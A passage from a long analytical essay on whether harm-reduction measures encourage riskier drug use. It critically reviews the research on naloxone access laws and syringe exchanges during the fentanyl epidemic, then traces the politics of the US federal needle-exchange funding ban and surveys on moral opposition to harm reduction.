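Many critics objected that passing a law does not by itself get naloxone to people. In CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018), Baltimore's health commissioner, Leana Wen, said the study assumed that a law immediately gave everyone easy access. The Conversation's *Naloxone remains controversial to some, but here's why it shouldn't be* added that naloxone was still scarce in New Hampshire and in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, where overdose deaths kept rising.

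Wen's description was inaccurate. Doleac and Mukherjee said they were measuring the effect of the laws, and that slow distribution would bias their estimates towards zero. They argued that if the laws changed little, the effects they found were all the more notable. They had almost no local figures on distribution, so they used Google searches for naloxone as a sign of interest, and found that these rose by 7% after a law.

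Their answer holds only if nothing else raised emergency visits at the same time. A large effect from a law that barely changed access could mean that people respond strongly to naloxone or that the law coincided with something else. Health Affairs' *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?* (2018) raised this concern and also questioned what had been driving naloxone use.

Weak access also undermines the conclusion about deaths. If a law gets naloxone to very few people, it will save very few lives even if nobody takes more risks. In that case, we can't infer anything about the offset share from a finding that deaths did not fall, because there was little benefit to offset.

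Baltimore's main program gave out an average of 508 naloxone kits a year from 2010 to 2014, then 2,515 in 2015 and 9,339 in 2016. Doleac and Mukherjee cited these figures as evidence that laws increase access. But Maryland's law took effect in October 2015, three months before their data on drug use and deaths ended, so most of the increase came too late to affect their results. R Street's objection that the follow-up never exceeded 12 months is fair for about half of the states, but wrong for early adopters such as Massachusetts, whose law dates from August 2012.

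### Fentanyl and the Midwest result

Fentanyl was spreading through the American heroin supply in the same years. Doleac and Mukherjee suggested that naloxone might have encouraged this, because users could be less careful about what they bought if naloxone was available to reverse an overdose. An article in The Conversation replied that data on fentanyl were too unreliable for anyone to adjust for its arrival, and that the link to naloxone was only an inference.

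Deaths involving fentanyl made up about four-fifths of the estimated rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest. Users who felt protected by naloxone could have sought out stronger drugs, or dealers could have begun mixing fentanyl into heroin for unrelated reasons. The checks on suicides, heart disease and car crashes cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a new supply of fentanyl would have affected none of them. A straight-line trend would not capture a sudden arrival of fentanyl either.

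Doleac and Mukherjee themselves suggested that deaths had not risen in the West because users there mostly bought black tar heroin, which does not mix easily with fentanyl. If so, the type of heroin on sale determined where fentanyl could spread, and deaths would have risen more in the Midwest than in the West whether or not states had passed naloxone laws.

In *The moral hazard of quantitative social science*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) doubted that the Midwest result was real. He thought the curves in the paper's early graphs were overfitted, and he saw no jump in the data points without them. He also asked how deaths could rise in the Midwest and stay level nationally without falling somewhere else. The paper did estimate falls in the Northeast and West, though these were not statistically significant. Doleac and Mukherjee later replaced the graphs with clearer ones.

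Regional results are also easier to get by chance. With four regions and no real effect in any of them, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change in deaths. Doleac and Mukherjee tested how much their results depended on single states by leaving out one at a time:

- Without Michigan, the rise in Midwestern deaths dropped from 14% to about 9% and was no longer significant. Without Ohio, it grew to about 19%.
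- Without Ohio, the estimated rise in Midwestern emergency visits dropped from 294 a quarter to 25.
- Without New York, the estimate for deaths in the Northeast changed from a small fall to a rise larger than the one in the Midwest.

The last result shows that one state can reverse the sign of the regional estimate, which makes that estimate a poor basis for policy. Doleac and Mukherjee concluded from it that deaths had probably risen in most of the Northeast, which could be taken to strengthen the case against naloxone. The estimates also depend on city size. In the largest cities, they all pointed towards fewer emergency visits and deaths, though none was statistically significant. In smaller cities, emergency visits rose by 23% and fentanyl deaths by 42%.

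### Surveys of drug use and other studies of deaths

Other researchers looked for riskier behaviour in more direct measures of drug use. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, studied 1999 to 2014 and found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers after states adopted naloxone access laws. They linked the laws to 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths. McClellan, Lambdin and colleagues (2018), in *Opioid-overdose laws association with opioid use and overdose mortality*, found 14% fewer deaths in states with naloxone access laws and no significant link between the laws and non-medical opioid use.

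Both findings on drug use are limited because such figures usually come from household surveys, which miss many of the heaviest users, including people who are homeless or in jail. People who take painkillers recreationally may also respond differently from people who inject heroin.

Doleac and Mukherjee's results on deaths conflict with those of Rees and colleagues, whose estimate of a 9% fall lies just outside Doleac and Mukherjee's confidence interval. Doleac and Mukherjee attributed the difference to their use of monthly figures for cities and counties, where Rees and colleagues had yearly figures for states, and to their inclusion of 2015, by which time many more states had passed laws. More detailed data help with timing, but the longer series used by Rees and colleagues ends in 2014 and so avoids some of the years in which fentanyl spread fastest. The later data are therefore not clearly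 a better guide to the effect of naloxone.

Neither study could show whether naloxone led young people to start using heroin. Bruzelius and colleagues (2023) examined this question in *Naloxone expansion is not associated with increases in adolescent heroin use*, using data on adolescents in 44 states from 2007 to 2019. They measured whether each adolescent had ever used heroin or injected drugs, which is a reasonable guide to new use because anyone that young who has done so must have started recently.

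Bruzelius and colleagues found that adopting a naloxone law was not associated with a change in heroin use or injecting. More naloxone dispensing by pharmacies was associated with 5% lower odds of having used heroin (95% confidence interval 1% to 8% lower) but 7% higher odds of having injected drugs (2% to 11% higher). Laws that allowed third-party prescriptions or dispensing without an individual prescription were associated with about 20% lower odds of heroin use, but not with a fall in injecting.

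Opponents of naloxone would predict the increase in injecting, which appeared with the better measure of access. But naloxone does not work against cocaine or methamphetamine, and it is hard to see why it would make young people inject more while fewer of them tried heroin. Bruzelius and colleagues calculated that a fairly weak unmeasured influence could explain both associations. The same caution applies to the apparent falls in heroin use, which supporters might cite as a benefit.

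Two studies followed patients prescribed opioids. Ghobadi (2024) found that after California required doctors to prescribe naloxone in some cases, they prescribed more naloxone and fewer opioids, but overdose visits, hospital stays and deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. CHCS's *Naloxone Prescribing Associated with Reduced Emergency Department Visits* describes a study in which high-risk patients in the American military health system who received naloxone with their opioids made 26% fewer emergency visits over the next 60 days than those who received only opioids.

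These patients actually had naloxone, so the studies are more direct than comparisons of state laws. Neither found the increase in emergency visits that risk compensation predicts. Still, doctors who prescribe naloxone may monitor their patients more closely, and people taking prescribed opioids for pain have less reason to seek a stronger high.

### The arrival of Narcan nasal spray

Until 2016, people who got naloxone from a pharmacy usually had to draw the right dose from a vial into a syringe and inject it in the right place. Evzio, an auto-injector, went on sale in 2014, but insured patients paid over four times as much for it as for generic naloxone, and uninsured patients paid over 16 times as much. Narcan, a nasal spray that needs no needle, assembly or training, reached the market in February 2016 for about the same price as the generic. Within a year it made up 62% of the naloxone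 pharmacies dispensed.

Peet and colleagues thought earlier studies conflicted because they ignored this change. They studied laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone without a doctor's prescription for each patient, using a version of difference-in-differences that does not use early adopters as controls. They looked separately at laws passed from 2010 to 2015, Narcan's arrival in states that already had such a law, and laws passed from 2016 to 2019.

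Before Narcan, an access law led to 1.41 more naloxone claims per 100,000 residents each quarter. After Narcan, states that already had a law dispensed 9.20 more. Deaths from opioids other than fentanyl and similar synthetic drugs did not change significantly before Narcan, then fell significantly in the states with laws. States that adopted laws after 2016 had similar reductions. A graph in NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* shows the difference in deaths reaching about one per 100,000 people two years after a law.

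The early figure of 1.41 claims per 100,000 people comes to only about 90 extra prescriptions a quarter in an average state of roughly 6.4 million. Doleac and Mukherjee's data end two months before Narcan went on sale, and they estimate 266 extra emergency visits per state each quarter over the same period. Pharmacy sales can hardly have caused three times as many extra visits as there were extra prescriptions. In some places, naloxone from community groups may account for the difference. In North Carolina, one group gave kits to more than 27,000 people in the three years after the state's law, or about 2,250 a quarter.

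The small number of claims also helps explain why deaths did not fall at first. If one pharmacy prescription in ten saved a life, 1.41 more claims per 100,000 would prevent 0.14 deaths, or about 8% of the 1.8 opioid deaths per 100,000 each quarter. That is about the smallest effect Doleac and Mukherjee could have detected. If only one prescription in twenty saved a life, they would probably have found no significant effect even if nobody had taken more risks.

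Part of the fall in deaths that Peet and colleagues found could reflect a faster spread of fentanyl in the states with laws, because they left out fentanyl deaths. They did so because fentanyl overdoses need faster treatment and larger doses of naloxone, but the spread of fentanyl can also move deaths from one category to another. If a state has 100 heroin deaths a year and dealers start adding fentanyl to half of the supply, about 50 of those deaths will count as fentanyl deaths instead. Deaths from other opioids will then seem to halve, although no lives have been saved.

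Treatment figures do not have this problem. Admissions for opioid addiction did not rise significantly after the early laws, but they did in the same states after Narcan arrived. This rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that naloxone makes people less willing to quit, and admissions are better evidence than a 1.4% fall in Google searches. Some of the increase may come from people who would otherwise have died and can now enter treatment.

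Deaths fell significantly only among non-Hispanic white people, and more among men than women. Pharmacies in rural counties, the poorest counties and those with more Black and Hispanic residents dispensed little extra naloxone. Chain pharmacies, which are more likely to stock it, were less common in rural areas. A law's date is therefore an even poorer guide to access in these places than elsewhere.

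### Alexeev's replication

Sergey Alexeev, a health economist at the University of Sydney, tried to reproduce the 2022 article from its original sources. In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) argues that the article's data, design and statistical methods were all faulty, and that the claimed moral hazard "lacks empirical support". Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, describes his objections in more detail in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper*.

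He could not reproduce the Google search figures for particular cities and states. He argues that Google does not provide monthly local figures for a topic as rarely searched as naloxone, and says the data have an "unverifiable origin". The searches were Doleac and Mukherjee's only broad evidence that the laws had increased interest in naloxone, though interest may still have risen even if the figures cannot be verified.

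Alexeev also failed to reproduce the crime results from public police records, which showed almost no opioid-related thefts in 2015. In the hospital data, 15 states lacked figures for some quarters and 10 had figures that did not match those in the article. Pennsylvania and West Virginia, which both had severe overdose problems, were missing altogether. Such gaps can create a false trend if states with many visits enter or leave the data around the time their laws take effect.

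Alexeev also found errors in the dates of the laws. Doleac and Mukherjee had tested earlier dates for four states and a date before the end of their data for Louisiana, and their results barely changed. But their date for Illinois was also doubtful. They used September 2015, whereas Peet and colleagues say that Illinois had a standing order in 2010. If the earlier date is right, Doleac and Mukherjee treated a large Midwestern state as lacking a law for more than five years when it had one. This error alone would probably not explain the Midwest result, which stayed positive whichever state they left out.

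He next objects to the statistical inference, the calculation of how easily chance could have produced the results. R Street had complained in 2018 that the paper did not examine whether errors in one month carried over to the next. Doleac and Mukherjee did group their errors by state, which is the usual remedy. But the finding on emergency visits would no longer be statistically significant if its true standard error were just 12% larger than the one they reported.

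For his own estimate, Alexeev used a triple difference, which adds another comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose opioid-related emergency visits rise by 15% in states with a law and 10% elsewhere. With difference-in-differences, the estimated effect of the law is the gap of 5 percentage points. If visits for unrelated conditions also rise by 5 points more in the states with laws, perhaps because more people there have gained insurance, the triple difference subtracts that second gap from the first, and the estimate is zero.

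The data in his *ECIN Replication Package* (2025) run from 2005 to 2018, including almost three years when Narcan was on sale. Using the corrected data and this design, he found that the laws neither raised nor lowered opioid-related emergency admissions, and told Filter that the result was "a very precise zero". If the interval is as narrow as he suggests, this is strong evidence against a 15% rise. A rise of 2% or 3% would be much harder to exclude, and Doleac and Mukherjee's own interval extended that low.

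Doleac and Mukherjee may have replied to the replication, but no reply has been found. Their 2018 answer to critics addressed Medicaid and some of the disputed law dates, but not the origin of the search data or the mismatched hospital records. Until they respond to those points, the emergency-visit result is weak evidence that naloxone encourages riskier use.

Alexeev's estimate concerns emergency admissions, so it does not show how many lives the laws saved or what share of that benefit riskier use might have cancelled. Nor does it separate the effect of rescues from the effect of changes in users' behaviour. The total could stay the same if survivors added some visits while other users became more careful, or if users overdosed more often while friends revived them at home without calling an ambulance.

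The replication also tests the effect of naloxone laws rather than of having naloxone at hand. Some users may take larger doses when they know a friend has the spray, even if too few do so to affect a state's hospital figures. To find out, researchers would need to compare what and how much the same people take with and without naloxone in the room.

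## Needle exchange re-examined during the fentanyl epidemic, 2019 to 2026

Most early research on needle exchange followed clients in a few cities and ended before fentanyl made each injection far more dangerous. Analisa Packham, an economist at Vanderbilt University, instead studied whole populations in counties across the United States. *Are Syringe Exchange Programs Helpful or Harmful?* (Packham, 2019) reported that new exchanges cut HIV diagnoses by up to 18.2% but raised opioid deaths by 25.4%. The peer-reviewed version, *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022), put the rise in deaths at 21.6%.

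### How Packham compared counties

Because no official list of American exchanges existed, Packham started from a 2017 directory and dated the openings by searching program histories, contacting staff and comparing yearly maps. She identified 86 openings in 79 counties between 2009 and 2016, and compared those counties with 1,491 that had no exchange. Her main analysis left out counties that had at least one year without a drug death.

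The counties with new exchanges were larger than the comparison counties, averaging 553,000 people against 137,000, and had more HIV and more opioid deaths. Packham used difference-in-differences, and her event studies found no significant difference in trends before the openings. Her preferred model compares counties within the same state and year, which removes the effect of state laws and of any statewide surge in fentanyl. She also tried newer methods that do not use early adopters as controls. With one of them she estimated a 17.8% rise in opioid deaths, so using early adopters as controls does not explain her result.

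She used death certificates to count deaths by county of residence. The federal HIV data omit small counts, which affected about three-quarters of her observations. Thirty-four states gave her full figures, and elsewhere she set the omitted counts to zero.

The table gives her preferred estimates, in cases per 100,000 people a year, with intervals calculated from her standard errors.

| Outcome | Average | Change after an opening | 95% confidence interval | Change in percent |
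|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV diagnoses | 6.2 | −0.96 | −1.76 to −0.16 | −15% |
| All drug deaths | 16.7 | +1.95 | +0.04 to +3.85 | +12% |
| Opioid deaths | 9.8 | +2.12 | +0.32 to +3.91 | +22% |
| Deaths from heroin or synthetic opioids | 3.7 | +2.51 | +0.93 to +4.10 | +68% |

The estimated 15% fall in HIV diagnoses is less certain than it first appears. With other sets of controls, the fall was 8% to 12% and not significant at the 5% level. Packham also notes that injecting accounts for nearly 10% of HIV cases on average, so preventing all of those infections would cut diagnoses in a typical county by about 10%, or somewhat more if it also prevented later sexual infections. A 15% fall is possible where injecting causes a larger share of cases, but the true effect is probably nearer the small end of the confidence interval.

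The rise in opioid deaths appeared in all 105 variations of the analysis that Packham charted, and was significant at the 5% level in 76. But its size varied a lot with the choice of counties. It was 9% in a comparison with counties that already had exchanges and 10% in the states with full HIV data, and neither figure was significant. (Packham writes that these checks all gave 14% to 23%, which does not match her table.) When she added back the counties with no drug deaths in some years, the rise was 52%.

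### Rural counties and later openings

| Counties with new exchanges | Number | Change in opioid deaths per 100,000 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 46 | +1.4 | −0.7 to +3.5 |
| Rural | 33 | +2.5 | 0.0 to +5.0 |
| Opened 2009–2012 | 24 | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| Opened 2013–2016 | 55 | +4.2 | +1.3 to +7.0 |

Packham suggests that deaths rose most in rural counties because treatment is scarcer and stigma stronger there, so an exchange makes injecting easier without offering a realistic way to stop. That is plausible, but the gap between rural and urban counties could easily be due to chance.

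The gap between exchanges that opened early and those that opened late is too large for that to explain. Packham attributes the gap to fentanyl, which reached the American market in 2013 and made any extra injecting more likely to kill.

The exchanges that opened between 2009 and 2012 don't fit this explanation well. Most were presumably still open in 2016, since Packham found only two closures in the whole period. If an exchange raises deaths whenever fentanyl is around, deaths should have risen in those counties too, but the estimate for them is a small fall. This is not decisive, because the estimate averages the fentanyl years with earlier ones, and older programs may have been better prepared. But it points to something that happened at about the time the later exchanges opened, rather than to exchanges themselves.

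### Four explanations for the extra deaths

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What Packham found |
|---|---|---|
| Clients inject more often or use stronger drugs | More or riskier injections by the same people, and extra deaths concentrated among clients | Opioid-related emergency admissions rose about 4% for each exchange opened in a state, and arrests for opioid possession rose 13% to 28% |
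| Users meet at the exchange and share suppliers | New contacts and new dealers among clients | No direct evidence |
| Fewer people quit | Fewer people entering treatment, and longer periods of injecting | Opioid treatment admissions in urban areas fell by 26%, but the interval runs from −61% to +9% |
| Fentanyl reached the same counties at the same time | Drugs seized by police in each county, tested before and after the opening | Fentanyl deaths rose most, but she had no measure of local supply |

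Emergency admissions and arrests could both rise when fentanyl arrives, whatever an exchange does, so neither can be used to tell the first explanation from the last. The admissions figures also cover whole states. Packham's evidence on quitting comes from an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, where staff referred clients to treatment at only 1% of visits. Clients return many times, so the share ever referred may be higher. Packham accepts that each piece of evidence is insufficient on its own.

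Clients would have to inject far more to produce the whole effect. Suppose injecting causes half of a county's opioid deaths and half of its injectors use the exchange. Clients then account for a quarter of the deaths, and their death rate would have to rise by 86% to raise the county's total by 21.6%. Clients in the 1990s studies reported injecting about as often as before. A switch to fentanyl could raise the death rate that much without any extra injections, but this would happen whether clients sought the drug out or dealers mixed it into the heroin.

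Fentanyl could bias a comparison of this kind if it reached the counties at different times. In an invented example, two counties in the same state each have 10 opioid deaths per 100,000 people a year through 2013. Fentanyl reaches the first in 2014 and the second in 2017, raising the annual rate to 16 in each. The first county also opens an exchange in 2014. Although the counties' trends match perfectly before then, the comparison would wrongly attribute 6 deaths per 100,000 to the exchange. Comparing only counties within the same state would not remove this error, because these two already share a state.

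Packham's other checks have the same limitation. Alcohol and traffic deaths did not change significantly after openings, but, like Doleac and Mukherjee's similar checks, this cannot rule out fentanyl. She also assigned 1,000 fictitious openings to counties at random, and almost none was followed by so large a rise, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But real exchanges do not open at random, and officials are more likely to approve one where drug use is getting worse.

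### Testing the critics' objections

Some critics rejected the result because of what it implied. Siegel (2022), in *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?*, objected that it contradicted 30 years of research, and quoted a federal statement that new exchange users are five times as likely to enter treatment as non-users. But people who choose to visit an exchange may already be readier to seek help, and most of the older research predates fentanyl. Don Des Jarlais, a longtime researcher of needle exchange, considers moral hazard inconceivable here because addicts respond differently to incentives, according to Exploring the Problem Space, a blog that quotes The Economist's coverage. Evidence that heroin users cut back when prices rise counts against so strong a claim.

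Stacey McKenna, who reviewed the paper for the think tank R Street, objected that Packham's directory could have missed exchanges that opened and then closed because they were no longer needed, leaving only those in counties with worsening problems. IDPC's *Needle and syringe programmes save lives*, a drug-policy network's reply to The Economist, makes the same point. This bias is possible, but many exchanges would have had to close unnoticed to explain a rise of a fifth. McKenna also pointed out that some exchanges had operated unofficially before their recorded opening. That would normally make the estimate too small, because part of any effect would already have happened.

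Packham did not know which services each exchange offered, including whether it gave out naloxone, though she notes that over half of American exchanges did. Naloxone probably matters a good deal. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* describes Massachusetts communities where opioid death rates were 27% to 46% lower with naloxone programs than without. A lack of naloxone could explain why an exchange failed to reduce deaths, but not why deaths rose faster than in counties with no exchange.

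The objection about local drug supply is much harder to answer. McKenna suggests that health workers who saw fentanyl coming may have used it to argue for an exchange, in which case the danger led to the program rather than the reverse. A similar pattern appears in Ontario, where *Exploring disparities* found that the three health areas with opioid death rates significantly above the provincial average in 2022 also generally handed out more needles and naloxone. Those figures cannot show which came first. In an *FAQ* on her website, Packham agrees that counties may open exchanges because the opioid crisis has hit them hard, but replies that the trends were similar beforehand. This addresses a problem that had been growing for years, but not a sudden change in supply. However, the critics have not produced county figures showing that fentanyl arrived when the exchanges opened.

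### Newer estimates and program closures

No replication or reanalysis of Packham's data has been found. The most useful reanalysis would add local test results from seized drugs to her model to check whether the rise in deaths remains.

Other recent studies of overdose and exchanges are more favourable but have weaker designs. In *Hospital admissions among people who inject opioids following syringe services program implementation*, Bornstein, Coye and colleagues (2020) counted 20 overdose admissions among people who inject opioids at a Miami hospital before Florida's first legal exchange opened and 6 afterwards. The study had no comparison county, and the exchange supplied naloxone, so friends may have revived some people who then never went to hospital. *All-cause mortality and overdose deaths among 4192 people who inject drugs* (2026) followed clients of a Stockholm exchange for ten years.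 Opioid overdose deaths and the share of clients reporting opioid use both fell, but Stockholm expanded methadone-type treatment and introduced take-home naloxone in the same period.

Closures are a cleaner test of whether exchanges raise deaths, because if they do, deaths should fall relative to similar counties after an exchange closes. The available reports, however, focus on HIV. West Virginia suspended the Kanawha County health department's exchange in 2018, and Mountain State Spotlight reports that HIV cases there then grew into an outbreak. Filter's *What Happens When a Syringe Exchange Is Shut Down* quotes a former client who said that naloxone seemed to have "disappeared into thin air", which would tend to raise deaths. Filter's *Study Projects HIV Surge After Scott County Syringe Program Closure* describes a model in which HIV transmission among drug users in the Indiana county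 rises by almost 60% over five years if the exchange stays shut.

A larger simulation, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026, modelled federal funding cuts. According to CU Anschutz, whose researchers ran it, overdose deaths in the worst case rose by 6.9%, or 15,600, over five years. (Psychiatric News gives 5,600 for the same scenario.) But the researchers had to assume some effect of exchanges on overdoses to build the model, so it cannot test Packham's claim about that effect.

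### Infections prevented against deaths added

Packham's two main estimates are both rates per 100,000 residents, so they can be compared directly. Taken at face value, they imply that a new exchange adds about 2.2 opioid deaths for each HIV diagnosis it prevents (2.1 deaths against 0.96 diagnoses). If an HIV infection were as bad as a death, the offset share would be about 220%. With modern treatment, an infection is much less harmful than a death, so the offset share would be several times higher.

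This comparison leaves out some of the benefits. Exchanges often test clients for HIV, which can turn up old infections and hide part of a fall in new ones. Unsterile injecting also causes hepatitis and infections of the heart, bone and skin. *Syringe services programs in the Bluegrass* (2021) used Medicaid records to test whether six such diagnoses, including HIV, changed after exchanges opened in rural Kentucky. Public Health Post's *Syringe Programs Reduce Harm in Rural Kentucky* reports that exchanges can reduce new infections. Packham found almost no effect on hepatitis C, though only in statewide figures.

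A county average also represents rare outbreaks poorly. Think Global Health counts 235 people diagnosed with HIV in Scott County's 2015 outbreak, and only one in 2020, after the exchange and other services had been running for years. In a rural county of 25,000 people, Packham's estimate comes to about 6 extra deaths in a decade. If an exchange there removed a 1-in-50 chance per decade of an outbreak that size, it would prevent about 5 infections a decade on average. That would offset only part of the harm from the 6 extra deaths, if those deaths were real.

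How we judge exchanges therefore depends mostly on whether they caused the extra deaths. The spread of fentanyl at the same time is the more likely explanation for most of the rise, because deaths did not rise in the counties that opened exchanges early and the increase was concentrated in the drug whose local supply Packham could not measure. Risk compensation could still explain part of the rise, but her data are too imprecise to show how much.

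Packham's study should somewhat change the views of readers who knew only the earlier reviews. Those reviews gave good evidence that exchanges reduce needle sharing, and Packham's HIV results are consistent with this. They gave much weaker evidence that exchanges don't affect overdose deaths across a whole county, and almost none about counties where fentanyl has just arrived. After her study, it is no longer safe to assume that a new exchange in such a county does no harm, or that clean syringes alone will reduce overdoses. This strengthens the case for supplying naloxone and treatment alongside the syringes. A case for closing exchanges would need evidence that deaths fall when they close.

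## Why the moral-hazard objection persisted, 1988 to 2026

In 1998 the American government concluded that needle exchange does not encourage drug use, but it continued to refuse to pay for such programmes. In 2026 officials were making much the same objection to fentanyl test strips, that they encourage drug use. The objection lasted partly because the evidence against it had gaps. Many opponents also dislike harm reduction for reasons that have little to do with how drug users respond to it, and better studies cannot settle those disagreements.

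### The federal ban on money for needle exchange

In 1988 Congress banned federal funding for needle exchange until someone could show that it was safe and effective, according to a medical review quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs*. By 1998 Congress had made risk compensation a legal test. The law let the health secretary find that exchanges reduced the spread of HIV and that they did not encourage the use of illegal drugs.

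Donna Shalala, President Clinton's health secretary, told Congress in February 1997 that needle exchanges could help prevent HIV, and asked her scientific agencies to keep studying their effect on drug use. On April 20, 1998, she announced that exchanges reduced HIV transmission and did not encourage drug use. Her department said a review had "now proven" that they could save lives "without losing ground in the battle against illegal drugs" (HHS 1998). In the same statement, the administration kept the ban on federal funding. Communities in 28 states already ran exchanges with state, local or private money, and the administration left them to decide whether to continue.

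The New York Times' *Ban on Federal Funds for Needle Exchange to Continue* (1998) describes a "bitter internal debate" before the decision. According to Baptist Press, the White House drug policy office and Republicans in Congress had opposed funding. Senator John Ashcroft objected to the finding itself, which he called "an intolerable message" that it was time to accept drug use as a way of life. The Washington Post's *Clinton Supports Needle Exchanges But Not Funding* (1998) adds that Senator Paul Coverdell introduced a bill to stop any health secretary from ever lifting the ban, regardless of the secretary's findings.

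The White House opposed a similar bill in the House. The Office of Management and Budget's *H.R. 3717* (1998) argued that the government's public health leaders should make the judgement, although the White House had just declined to act on their judgement. The House passed a ban that April. Several weeks later, the Senate voted 52 to 46 to add one to a tobacco bill, according to *Needle ban could halt some indirect research*.

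Health officials became more confident. In a passage that Drug Policy Facts reprints, Surgeon General David Satcher wrote in 2000 of "conclusive scientific evidence" that exchanges work and do not encourage drug use. In 2011 Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius formally determined that an exchange would reduce drug abuse as well as HIV. An earlier repeal of the ban had not lasted, but Congress loosened the ban in 2015 after the HIV outbreak in Scott County, Indiana. Exchanges in areas at risk of an outbreak could then use federal money for operating costs, but still not for syringes.

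### MacCoun's three questions

MacCoun (2012), in *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction*, distinguishes reducing the average harm of each dose, which he calls "micro-harm reduction", from reducing total harm to society, which also depends on how much people use. Supporters who cite safer injections and opponents who fear more injections can easily talk past each other.

In 1998 MacCoun proposed three questions for finding out what an opponent of needle exchange objects to:

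1. Would you still oppose it if new evidence suggested that it lowered total harm?
2. If so, would you still oppose it if harm fell and drug use did not rise?
3. If so, would you object to drug use that did no harm at all?

People who answer no to the first question object only to the results they expect, so good evidence should be able to change their minds. Those who answer yes to the first and no to the second think that extra drug use is bad even when total harm falls. Those who answer yes to all three oppose drug use for some reason other than harm. MacCoun tests the third question by asking audiences about an imaginary drug, Rhapsodol, which gives half an hour of pleasant visions and has no lasting effects. Even in Berkeley, some people find it objectionable or want it banned.

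Congress's test resembled the second question, because it asked about drug use rather than total harm. If an exchange cut the risk of HIV per injection by a third, clients would have to inject 50% more often to cancel that gain, but the exchange could have failed the legal test on evidence of a 2% rise. Nobody could strictly prove that an exchange passed, because every study leaves room for a small increase. Shalala decided that exchanges had passed anyway, but the ban stayed. Some of the ban's defenders would presumably have answered yes to the second question, though others may not have believed her.

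### Doubts that better evidence could answer

People had reasonable grounds for not believing her. Filter cigarettes had already led people to smoke more, and researchers relied mostly on exchange clients' own reports of their drug use. The National Research Council panel had found almost no data on people who had never injected, and only a year earlier Bruneau had found more HIV among exchange users in Montreal.

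Doubters found new material in later research. Some men used condoms less once they had PrEP. In 2018 and 2019, economists reported more emergency visits after naloxone laws and more opioid deaths after needle exchanges opened. Both drug results have serious weaknesses, but they came from competent researchers using population-wide data. Someone who followed only the headlines could reasonably have thought the objection was gaining support.

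### Objections that a null result does not answer

Suppose a careful study finds that people in a city inject 1,000 times a day both before and after a needle exchange opens. That should reassure anyone who feared more drug use, but not someone who thinks that injecting is wrong and that whoever supplies the needle shares the blame, because the state now supplies needles for some of those injections.

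*There's a lot of agreement around harm reduction* (2019), an essay in Cato Unbound, describes the view that people who choose drugs should live with the consequences and that harm reduction helps them do wrong. The writer considers this view "tragically, catastrophically mistaken", but urges fellow supporters of harm reduction to argue against it directly instead of repeating that harm reduction is evidence-based.

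*Harm Reduction and Moral Desert in the Context of Drug Policy* (Porter, 2020) examines the related belief that drug users who suffer or die get what they deserve, so protecting them may be kind but is unjust. Porter replies that even if people should get what they deserve, avoidable harm is a poor match for the wrong of taking drugs. In the fentanyl years, for example, whether a user survived could depend on what a dealer had mixed into the heroin, which had nothing to do with how badly the user had behaved.

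The complaint that harm reduction sends the wrong message is partly a claim that more people will start using drugs, which researchers can check. It is also an objection to official acceptance of drug use, which Ashcroft could have found intolerable even if nobody started using drugs as a result.

Politicians have to deal with both kinds of objection. The Canadian study *Public support for harm reduction* draws on research into "morality policy", which proposes that officials play down the evidence and choose policies for their symbolic value when the public disagrees about whether a group deserves help. Clinton's decision fits this account, since he kept a ban even though his own health secretary considered the conditions for lifting it met. According to *Perspectives of U.S. harm reduction advocates on persuasive message strategies*, studies of drug-policy debates in Sweden, Australia and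 Britain also found that evidence played a minor role.

### Surveys of moral disapproval

If disapproval also makes people expect harmful side effects, it could sustain the objection even among those who think they are judging the evidence. MacCoun's surveys come close to testing this. In 2004 he asked each of 1,050 Californians about one of four risky activities, chosen at random.

| Activity and proposed safeguard | Favoured trying to stop it | Favoured making it safer |
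|---|---|---|
| Heroin (clean needles) | 85% | 50% |
| Smoking (less harmful tobacco) | 72% | 65% |
| Teenage sex (free condoms) | 53% | 64% |
| Skateboarding (parks with safety equipment) | 23% | 86% |

Half of those asked favoured clean needles, so outright opposition was less common than the politics of the ban might suggest. People who thought a safeguard morally appropriate also tended to think it effective. Those who disapproved of a safeguard may have rated it less effective for that reason, but they may equally have disapproved because they thought it would fail.

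In 2005 MacCoun asked another 993 Californians to describe one of six behaviours, from injecting heroin to eating fast food. Those who called the behaviour immoral, disgusting, irresponsible or dangerous leaned more towards stopping it than making it safer, and disgust was the best single predictor of this preference. He concluded that opposition to harm reduction comes from "moral outrage" rather than views about managing risk.

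His results don't fully support that. The four descriptions were associated with more support for stopping the behaviour, but none of them was clearly associated on its own with less support for harm reduction. "Dangerous" is also partly a judgement about risk. In the first survey, people who thought heroin did more harm to its users were more likely to prefer stopping its use. Only about a quarter of eligible households took part in the second survey.

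MacCoun then looked for a case in which liberals would reject harm reduction. He asked 58 graduate students at Berkeley, most of them liberal, about either heroin or ritual female genital cutting, which an Italian doctor had proposed replacing with a symbolic prick under anaesthetic. Students asked about heroin preferred providing clean needles to trying to stop its use, but those asked about genital cutting preferred trying to stop it to offering the safer ritual. Differences in moral outrage accounted for roughly two-fifths of the gap in support for harm reduction. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people of any political leaning may refuse to make a practice safer if they find it abhorrent enough. Some critics of the Italian plan also argued, much as Ashcroft had, that it amounted to tacit approval of the practice.

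Wylie, Sharma and Gantman (2022), in *Anything that looks like smoking is bad*, separated disapproval from perceived danger. According to Scientific American's *Changing Perceptions about Harm Can Temper Moral Outrage*, they surveyed more than 1,000 Americans about smoking, risky sex and gun ownership. The more strongly people condemned a behaviour, the less they supported making it safer. But for guns and risky sex, those who thought the behaviour more harmful supported safeguards more. Support for harm reduction was lowest among people who, like those who answer yes to MacCoun's third question, still called the behaviour wrong when told to imagine it harmless.

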